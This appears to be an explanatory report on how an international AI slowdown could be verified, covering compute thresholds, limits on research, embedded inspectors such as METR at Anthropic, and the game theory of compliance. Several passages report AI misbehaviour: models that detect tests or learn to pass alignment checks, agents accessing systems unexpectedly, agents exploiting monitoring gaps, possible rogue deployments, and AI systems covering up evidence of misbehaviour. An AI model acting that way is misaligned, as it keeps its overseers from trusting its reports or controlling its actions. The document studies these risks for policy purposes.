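Lucid Computing acknowledges that its system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips. The company offers researchers space in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one installed cabinet there and does not guarantee any AI chips.

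Amodo's assessment of the whole field, which Lucid summarises, finds significant progress on the algorithms for checking repeated computations. But it rates the security of the computers that would run these checks, the correct installation of network taps, and physical security as "not on track". Hostile experts have not yet begun trying to defeat a system of repeated computations.

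## Can advances in software and research be restricted?

Even if inspectors could check every calculation on every declared chip, a fixed limit on compute would permit more capable models every year, because training methods and data keep improving.

### How quickly a compute threshold weakens

Suppose governments ban training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP because models of that size are dangerous with today's methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then four years later a developer can build an equally dangerous model with:

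10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At the chip speed assumed in the earlier examples, a 100-day run would then need about 360 chips instead of 29,000. Satellites should find a site with 29,000 chips but would probably miss one with 360. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors must monitor either a growing share of the world's compute or a large share from the start.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, and several newer estimates are higher. The best current figure comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence. Its best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

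| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after four years | Equipment for that run | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 chips for 100 days | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 chips for 100 days | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²² | 3 chips for 100 days | 2 years |
| 50 times | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 chip for 11 hours | 1.2 years |

The last two rows are hard to believe as four-year forecasts. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly rate would mean that training became about a million times more efficient between them. Epoch AI doubts that the differences between their designs could explain a gain that large.

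The estimates vary because the data are poor. Companies seldom publish how much compute they used, especially for reinforcement learning. A common method is to look for later models that matched an earlier one's score with less compute, but a few unusual models can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless analyst could extrapolate this fivefold gain in a month to a yearly improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

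Researchers also measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed and finds progress of only 1.6× a year. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. The catch-up rate is more relevant to a threshold, because a regulator wants to know how little compute anyone would need to reproduce a model already known to be dangerous.

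Progress may also have sped up since February. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss alone cannot show how much of this comes from better methods and how much from more compute.

Epoch AI has also published a figure for the falling price of using a finished model, which is easy to confuse with these. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. That price also depends on competition and cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both influences and attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms. Cheaper use does not weaken a training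 threshold, but it would let a hidden project run more AI systems as researchers on the same chips.

Governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up. At the tenfold rate, they would have to cut it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP within two years, and inspectors would then have to account for nearly every chip. A limit on pretraining loss would hold up better as pretraining improved, but it would be harder to inspect. Inspectors can see a large data centre from outside, but they would need access to a model to measure its loss. Companies could also use their time under the limit to look for better training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) takes this drawback from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI.

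### What makes research easier or harder to monitor

A lasting limit would therefore have to slow research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a machine learning workshop paper by one of the researchers behind MIRI's draft treaty, examines how states could check that scientists were obeying a ban on certain research. It leaves open which research should be banned.

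Research is easier to detect when it needs many chips. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in two days. Nobody knows how to find every cluster of this size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a team trying to advance the frontier would eventually need bigger tests.

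The number of people to watch is also limited. Scher roughly estimates that states would have to monitor thousands of people if they covered only technical staff at frontier companies, and tens of millions if they included all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable figure. A ban would also deter many of these people, since most scientists and investors would not risk prison or losing their money.

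Scher guesses that a ban would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would shrink to about 1.26-fold at the upper end of that range. The compute needed to match a model trained at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 20 years to fall to 10²⁴, instead of two. The guess is speculative, but the calculation shows why a ban could be valuable even if some people broke it.

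Automated AI research could undo much of this advantage. Today a secret project needs skilled people, any of whom might report it. Once AI systems can do the work, such a project needs little more than chips and a capable model, which it can copy as often as its chips allow. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can do it only on chips they know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and thinks they become a more serious one if models become good at AI research before states reach an agreement.

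### Scher's 28 mechanisms

The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms in four groups. Five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, could make states more confident that others were complying, although they are not verification in the usual sense.

| Group | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations | A small project leaves few traces |
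| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Misses anyone who has not declared their work |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Reviews of training code and data, monitoring what models write | Works only on chips that inspectors monitor |
| Preventing the spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Securing model weights and unpublished methods | Secrets may be small and easy to steal |

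Some of these measures could start quickly because governments already do something similar. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer rewards, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site in a member state at short notice, though no state has ever used this right. Lie detectors are much less promising because scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening.

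Inspectors could also test models for improvements that the permitted compute and methods could not explain. But nobody can yet accurately predict a model's abilities from the compute and methods used to train it, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. An unexpected score would therefore justify an investigation but would not be enough to prove a violation.

#### A worked case: reviewing training code

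Scher considers reviewing training code especially valuable because it could stop a covert team from using its discoveries on large, monitored clusters. Suppose a team has 16 undeclared H100s, few enough to escape registration under MIRI's draft, and finds a method that cuts the compute needed for training tenfold. In 100 days its chips can perform about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, enough with the new method to train a model that previously required 5.5 × 10²³.

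To train something more powerful, the team applies to use a declared data centre for a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, supposedly to build a medical model. The run is just under the draft's ban of 10²⁴. With the secret method, however, the result would be as capable as an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the limit. The review could work like this:

1. The team submits all the code for the run before training begins.
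2. An AI system compares the methods in the code with those already known, and tells inspectors whether it has found a new one that could advance frontier AI. The inspectors do not need to read the code.
3. If the system finds one, the inspectors withhold approval and ask where the method came from.
4. If they approve the run, they later repeat a sample of the calculations to confirm that the data centre ran the code they reviewed.

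The team might disguise the new method as an old one or write code that misleads the reviewing system. Even if the review worked perfectly, the team could keep using its own 16 chips. But it would not get the extra compute it needed, and its application might expose the project.

The inspectors would also have to review the data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. A ban that covered only algorithms would have missed most of that progress. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for larger models.

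Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated text developers may use in training, or which subjects the training data may cover. Both rules would be hard to define, and the methods for proving which data a model was trained on are not ready for use.

### The costs to science

Several of the mechanisms would amount to close surveillance of scientists. Inspectors could search researchers' files, require monitoring software on their work computers, and make them work in secure rooms without their own phones. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could harm permitted work by applying the rules badly.

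Automated checks could reduce the intrusion by reporting only suspected violations to people. They would not remove the risk, because a government that controlled them could change what they search for. Whistleblower channels are much less intrusive, which is a good reason to begin with them.

The line between safety research and capabilities research is also unclear. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems, and be honest and harmless. A better method for this stage could therefore make a model both safer and more capable. Banning it would slow the safety work that the restriction was meant to make time for, but capabilities would continue to improve if officials allowed it.

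Under one of Scher's mechanisms, researchers would register their plans in advance, much as doctors must get approval for clinical trials. This would prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. But reviewers would have to predict what a study might lead to, which Scher acknowledges is inherently difficult. They would be most likely to misjudge new ideas, which safety researchers also need.

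No agreement could withdraw what scientists have already published. States could stop further publication and protect the methods that companies still keep secret, but these methods are often small enough for an employee to remember or a spy to copy. Scher estimates that the open-source community may be several months behind the frontier. A covert project could start from the open-source level, so secrecy would delay it at first but would not assure anyone that it had made no progress since.

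### Released weights and distillation

Publicly released model weights are harder to control than published methods. People can use them without a large training run, and a limit on new training does not affect copies they already have. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that ran on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that continued, a limit on the largest developers would do very little to delay the spread of existing capabilities.

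To keep models that can do AI research from spreading, Scher would first try to prevent developers from building them. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5 percent of the training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The next defence would be to secure model weights better and restrict their release. Both measures would come too late for any such model whose weights are already public, and Scher doubts that company security could withstand an attack by a well-equipped state.

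Distillation spreads capabilities even when the weights stay secret, because a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the student would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would then cover the teacher but not the student, unless the rules also counted the teacher's compute toward the student's total.

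DistilBERT is a small, old language model, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models. Distillation also requires an existing teacher model, so it is a greater problem for pacing than for a halt. Leading companies could watch for customers who collect outputs on a large scale, but they could not monitor anyone who ran a teacher with public weights on private computers.

### Would it be enough to limit the largest experiments?

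Supporters of a narrower rule can reply that states need not watch every scientist, because the most important advances depend on large experiments. If inspectors stopped those experiments, researchers would struggle to find out which of their ideas worked on frontier models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this argument. It attributes 72 percent of the measured gains in efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers. The benefit grew with the size of the training run. Epoch AI reports that transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions may have been a few inventions whose benefits grew as companies added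 compute. A cap on compute would stop those benefits from growing.

However, the experiments used no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the study extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. The argument may also apply less to progress from better data.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that a cap on compute would slow progress only a little, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and compute grows only modestly in that time. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The new model is as good as one that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods, so efficiency has improved 3.3-fold. If the company had kept compute at 10²⁵, the new methods would still have been 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones. Davidson wants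 companies to publish the real figures, which would show how much difference a cap would make.

A limit on large experiments would still be much easier to check than a ban on research, because it applies to the clusters inspectors are most likely to find. If it slowed the yearly gain in training efficiency from tenfold to threefold, it would take about four years, instead of two, before a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP could be trained with 10²⁴. That could be enough for a pacing agreement meant to last a few years. A halt lasting decades would also have to restrict research on small clusters. To enforce that, states would depend mainly on informants, intelligence services and most scientists' willingness to obey the law.

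## Can inspectors inside companies make up for missing technology?

Power meters and network taps reveal little about what researchers are trying to discover, but an inspector inside the company could interview them and read their plans. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China could therefore verify a slowdown without waiting for better equipment. Choussat and Khoja both work at the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, suggested the idea.

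### Whole-lab inspection

Under a proposal called whole-lab inspection, each country would place inspectors in the other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, examine the hardware and question staff. They could also read the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see about as much as the company's head of security does, but could not run or change anything.

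According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and log experiments to keep track of compute. A company would mainly have to let the inspectors read these records. AI agents could then search the records and pass anything suspicious to a person.

| Rule | How inspectors would check it |
|---|---|
| Limits on autonomous AI research | Start with the jobs that use the most compute and find out whether they are capabilities research; track how long agents work alone and how much compute goes to internal inference |
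| Human approval of major steps | Confirm that AI systems do not start training runs or authorise releases themselves |
| Limits on post-training | Measure how much a model improved, and see which abilities the training data target |
| Restrictions on data centres | Confirm that a site reserved for inference cannot do pretraining, and that shutdown switches work |

Inspectors could find out things that the technical methods cannot detect. For example, an inspector can read the instructions that staff gave to a thousand copies of a permitted model to see whether they are answering customers or designing the next model. Power meter readings cannot distinguish between these uses. Some judgements would remain hard, since the same reinforcement learning experiment may serve both safety and capabilities, but the inspector could at least ask the researcher what the experiment was for and compare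 the answer with messages written at the time.

Most other verification proposals try to protect each side's secrets from the other, so they need equipment that neither side can tamper with. Choussat and Khoja do not dispute that this equipment is not ready, but their proposal avoids the need for it by letting inspectors see the secrets. They think such inspections could support a slowdown for many years while researchers develop better verification tools.

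### How much would inspection give away?

A company that admitted a rival's inspectors would show them how it trains its models. Choussat and Khoja think this would do the company little harm, because states can already steal the information. Employees change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs in company chat channels. A foreign government could also bribe or coerce staff, hack the company, or plant spyware in the hardware it buys.

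Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment suggest that it still has information to protect, even though company security is weak. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping competitors, but admitted that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic would have had little reason to weaken a report it had invited if it had thought its rivals already knew the redacted information.

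A rough calculation shows how much could be at stake. At the tenfold yearly rate that Epoch AI considers most likely, seven months of better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of:

10^(7/12) ≈ 3.8

If the American lead of about seven months came entirely from better methods, a Chinese company that learned all of them would need only about a quarter as much compute as it does now to match an American model. Part of the lead probably comes from having more chips, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

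The loss of secrets would also matter less while an agreement held, because American inspectors would be watching for forbidden runs at Chinese companies. It would matter most if China had a hidden project that could use the methods, or if the agreement collapsed. American negotiators would worry about both cases anyway. Secrets do leak, as Choussat and Khoja say, but a delay of months still preserves much of a lead, and an inspector with access to the code could remove that delay.

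Every organisation that holds a company's secrets also becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key from it that gave access to public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

### Embedded evaluators and the example of banks

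The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan for pacing AI would do some of the same work as whole-lab inspectors. They don't answer to a foreign state, so a company can show them far more without helping a rival country.

Inspectors would check a company's safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks, alongside the staff. A supervisor who is there all the time can follow decisions as the bank makes them, instead of relying on what it later chooses to report.

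In September, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. It had also engaged the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise in testing frontier models and owning no shares in the company they assess.

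Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details. METR can therefore publish a verdict that Anthropic dislikes, but it may have to leave out the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

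METR has since published a review of how Anthropic assesses the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and its two November reports on the speed of AI research. Much of that work had begun before the announcement, because METR's staff had been at Anthropic since 12 August.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a looser, voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

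The Accord set no dates, but the White House added them on 3 December, after its AI task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

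The White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents did access systems in unexpected ways in July, so a competent auditor could do useful work. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models, so an auditor could confirm that a company had met all of them while its research was speeding up.

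### What METR could establish in 2026

METR has had more access to frontier companies than any other evaluator whose results are public, so its work is the best available test of what inspectors inside companies can learn. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, read the model's unedited written reasoning, and see private information about how the company used and monitored AI.

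METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly resistant to security measures. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that METR had identified the right kind of danger, but the warning did not prevent the attack.

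Insiders can also catch errors in a company's safety case. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR found the sample too small and the questions too crude, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

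The August risk report shows how a public account can differ from a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public version was not false, but it made a threshold that Anthropic had nearly reached look further away.

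For the October assessment, Anthropic, which could refuse individual requests, supplied figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, along with test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted evidence, so readers know roughly what is missing. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let elected officials check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

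METR's Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that better access alone would not fix this. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to pass them. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work less like auditors and more like scientists, who investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can.

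These cases suggest how far different claims can rest on the word of insiders:

| Claim | What insiders can establish |
|---|---|
| A company waited before using a new model in its research | Strong evidence, because records show when staff got access; METR used such dates at Anthropic |
| A declared training run obeyed the rules | Good evidence, if the logs are complete and the inspectors can read the code and data |
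| A public risk report agrees with the internal one | Strong evidence, from comparing the two |
| Capabilities are advancing at a particular rate | Only a rough estimate, as METR's wide range of possible rates at Anthropic shows |
| A company's models will remain under control | Weak evidence, because nobody has a reliable test |
| Nobody is running a forbidden project elsewhere | Almost none |

The waiting periods that Amodei proposes are therefore much easier for insiders to verify than a rule that safety must keep up with capabilities.

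### Can evaluators be independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with banking. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot send them away. Gyges writes that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's roughly 35 employees are too few to watch a company of thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges adds that some of METR's recent funding came through a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

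METR's own account of the spring pilot strengthens the objection. Any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. During the autumn assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

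Still, METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, including that the company may have passed its own warning threshold months before it announced anything. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it can afford to hire more people. The evidence supports a narrower complaint than Gyges's verdict that METR is no check at all, namely that a company can end the arrangement when the findings become too damaging, which is when outsiders would need it most. A law requiring frontier companies to admit evaluators, like the one Amodei now proposes, would remove much of that weakness.

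Inspectors from a rival state would have different biases. They would have no friendships to protect, but they might exaggerate a violation to slow the company down, or copy what they read. The company would also have reason to tell them as little as possible.

### Too much work to read

AI agents produce far more text than a few inspectors can follow. A person reading one item a minute for eight hours a day would need 146 days to get through the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July. Six people would need nearly five working weeks, and the agents would have produced much more by then.

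Random samples help less here than they do with training runs. If one message in 10,000 revealed a violation, a sample of 300 would have only a 3 percent chance of including it. Choussat and Khoja would first check the jobs that use the most compute, which should expose a large forbidden training run. But a handful of agents could discover a better training method using a few chips, and inspectors would check their work among the last.

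Inspectors would therefore need AI to do most of the reading. Choussat and Khoja suggest using the company's own agents or trusted ones from outside. The company's agents might share the faults the inspectors were looking for, and a dishonest company could train them to overlook certain things. Outside agents would avoid this problem but might be less capable than the unreleased model they were checking.

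The records may also be unreliable. METR tested the systems that leading companies use to monitor their own agents and found gaps that an agent could exploit. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to guard their monitoring tools as closely as other critical security systems. Even an inspector who can read every log would miss an entry that an agent had deleted, unless a separate record of the same work survived.

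### Projects in other places

An inspector at one company cannot see what a competitor, an army laboratory or an undeclared data centre is doing. Choussat and Khoja would deal with this by tracking chips from the factory, with satellite images and electricity records as an extra precaution. They believe auditing the chip suppliers would let the two countries count the existing chips with confidence.

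But knowing how many chips exist is easier than knowing where they all are, and even a small error in the count could hide a large project. Whole-lab inspection would not reduce that error, so it depends on chip tracking as much as the technical schemes do.

Inspectors inside a company might still notice signs of a secret project elsewhere. Several senior researchers might suddenly leave without saying where they were going, a training method might appear in the code with no record of the experiments behind it, or someone might copy a model's weights to an unknown destination. A state that knew what the inspectors could read would try to keep the secret project separate from the company, but it would then lose the help of its most experienced teams or have to explain why they had left.

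### Would either government let the inspectors in?

Choussat and Khoja think a crisis could persuade the United States and China to accept mutual inspection. Rogue agents, mass unemployment or AI-assisted terrorism would harm both countries wherever the technology came from, so each has a reason to monitor what the other is building. If the United States slowed its own companies and offered mutual inspection, they expect China would have a strong incentive to accept.

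Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to such inspections, and companies that hide their methods from American competitors would probably resist showing them to Chinese officials. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads, but counting warheads does not teach inspectors how to build better ones, as inspecting an AI company might.

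Choussat and Khoja propose that if either country refuses or later expels the inspectors, the other should slow that country's AI development with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. These measures are part of the strategy of pressure and carry the same risk of escalation, so the proposal avoids the need for new technology only as long as both governments cooperate.

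The American or Chinese government could start by sending inspectors into its own companies. Choussat and Khoja think this could happen quickly after a political shock. American companies could not dismiss government inspectors with legal powers, and those inspectors could read what Anthropic withheld from the public. But the Chinese government would have little reason to believe their reports.

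## Would states agree to limits, keep to them and punish violations?

Inspectors can only gather evidence. The governments that send them must want an agreement, keep to it when cheating looks advantageous, and act when a rival breaks it.

### How fear of losing control changes the race

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back their frontier developers. A country scores 4 points if it races alone, because it gains a large lead, and 3 if both hold back. It scores 2 if both race and 1 if only its rival races. The American score comes first in each cell.

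| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China each score one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

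These scores leave out loss of control. Suppose that a race by either country carries a 10 percent chance of it, and that it would cost both countries 20 points, whichever one built the system. The expected cost is 2 points, which comes off every outcome except mutual restraint:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

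Now each country does best by doing what the other does, whether that is holding back or racing. This is an assurance game, in which neither side wants to cheat but each needs to be confident that the other won't.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same two rivals can be in either situation, depending on how dangerous they think AI is. In this example, the situation changes when they put the chance of losing control at 5 percent. Both governments have to believe the risk is that high. If one puts it at only 2 percent, it will race, and the other then does best to race too.

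Fear of losing control also reduces how confident each side needs to be that the other will hold back. If the danger is 10 percent, the United States should hold back when it thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 25 percent if the danger is 20 percent, and rises to 83 percent if the danger is 6 percent. Governments that are only slightly worried therefore need the best verification.

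The example assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If the second racer raised the chance of disaster by more than five percentage points, each country would do better to stop even if its rival continued.

It is hard to tell from public statements whether the US and Chinese governments want mutual restraint or mean to race, because a government with either aim might say the same things. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a Chinese government summary of the September summit which affirms that "AI must be kept under human control". But China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins.

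Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the United States and China could agree without trusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she argues that they will not settle their differences over surveillance, censorship or military AI, but that neither would benefit from systems that copy themselves, evade oversight or speed up the development of their own successors. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in AI research done by AI alone or more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. If those signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified work.

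This could suit governments that disagree about the danger, because one that thought it remote would expect never to have to slow down. But the signs are hard to measure. Even METR could only roughly estimate the speed-up at Anthropic, and two rival governments would have to agree on a figure when one of them had a reason to dispute it.

### How likely must detection be?

Suppose a state that keeps to an agreement scores 0. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains G. If the others catch it, it loses L. With a chance of detection d, cheating pays when:

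(1 − d)G > dL

This is the same as:

d < G / (G + L)

| Gain from undetected cheating (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Cheating pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 100 | 30 | 77% |

Inspectors who miss most violations can still deter a state from cheating if the penalty is severe, but they have to catch five out of six if it is mild. The last row is the most worrying for AI, because a government that expects a hidden project to bring lasting dominance may risk a heavy penalty for it. A government that expects the project to escape its control would put G much lower, or even below zero.

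Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences severe enough, that compliance is the rational choice. If the records, satellites and informants described earlier each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden site, together they would expose it 87.5 percent of the time, which is enough for every row in the table. If the site were small and full of smuggled chips, only the informants might work, and a 50 percent chance of detection is enough for only the first two rows.

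The formula also assumes that a state caught cheating will be punished. If other states respond only some of the time, the chance of detection must be multiplied by the chance of a response. With G = 10 and L = 30, a 50 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating if punishment were certain. But if the cheater thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that anyone will act, the product is 20 percent, which is too low to deter it.

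Punishing on weak evidence does not solve this. If an honest state has a 10 percent chance of wrongly receiving the same penalty, it gains less by staying honest, and the detection rate needed to deter it from cheating rises from 25 percent to about 33 percent.

The others also have to find the project in time. Suppose a secret project takes twelve months and they have a 5 percent chance of discovering it each month. The chance that they find it before it finishes is:

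1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent

If governments need four months to agree on a response and carry it out, only a discovery in the first eight months is useful. The chance of that is 34 percent, still above the 25 percent needed for deterrence with G = 10 and L = 30. But if AI does much of the research and the project takes six months, only a discovery in the first two months is useful. The chance then falls to about 10 percent, which is too low to deter violations even though the inspectors are as good as before. Faster research therefore weakens an agreement unless governments decide beforehand how they will respond.

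### American and Soviet missile inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best example of rivals verifying an agreement by allowing inspections on their own territory. The United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors counted missiles at bases, watched their destruction and, for the first three years, could make up to twenty short-notice visits a year.

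The treaty also dealt with a problem similar to telling permitted AI work from forbidden work. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile with one stage that looked very much like a stage of the banned SS-20. Up to thirty American inspectors therefore lived near the factory and checked what left it. They could measure large containers and used an X-ray machine to look inside missile canisters. Soviet inspectors did similar work at a plant in Utah.

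A banned missile stage differs in size from a permitted one, but the same AI chip can do both permitted and forbidden work. Inspectors can count chips as they leave a factory, but someone still has to monitor them for years afterwards. A small violation of missile limits also mattered less, because each side had thousands of other nuclear warheads and a few dozen hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance of power. A hidden AI project might change that balance if it led to recursive self-improvement.

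The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American intelligence had found what it considered clear evidence, but the United States tried for five years to bring Russia back into compliance without success, and left the treaty in 2019.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

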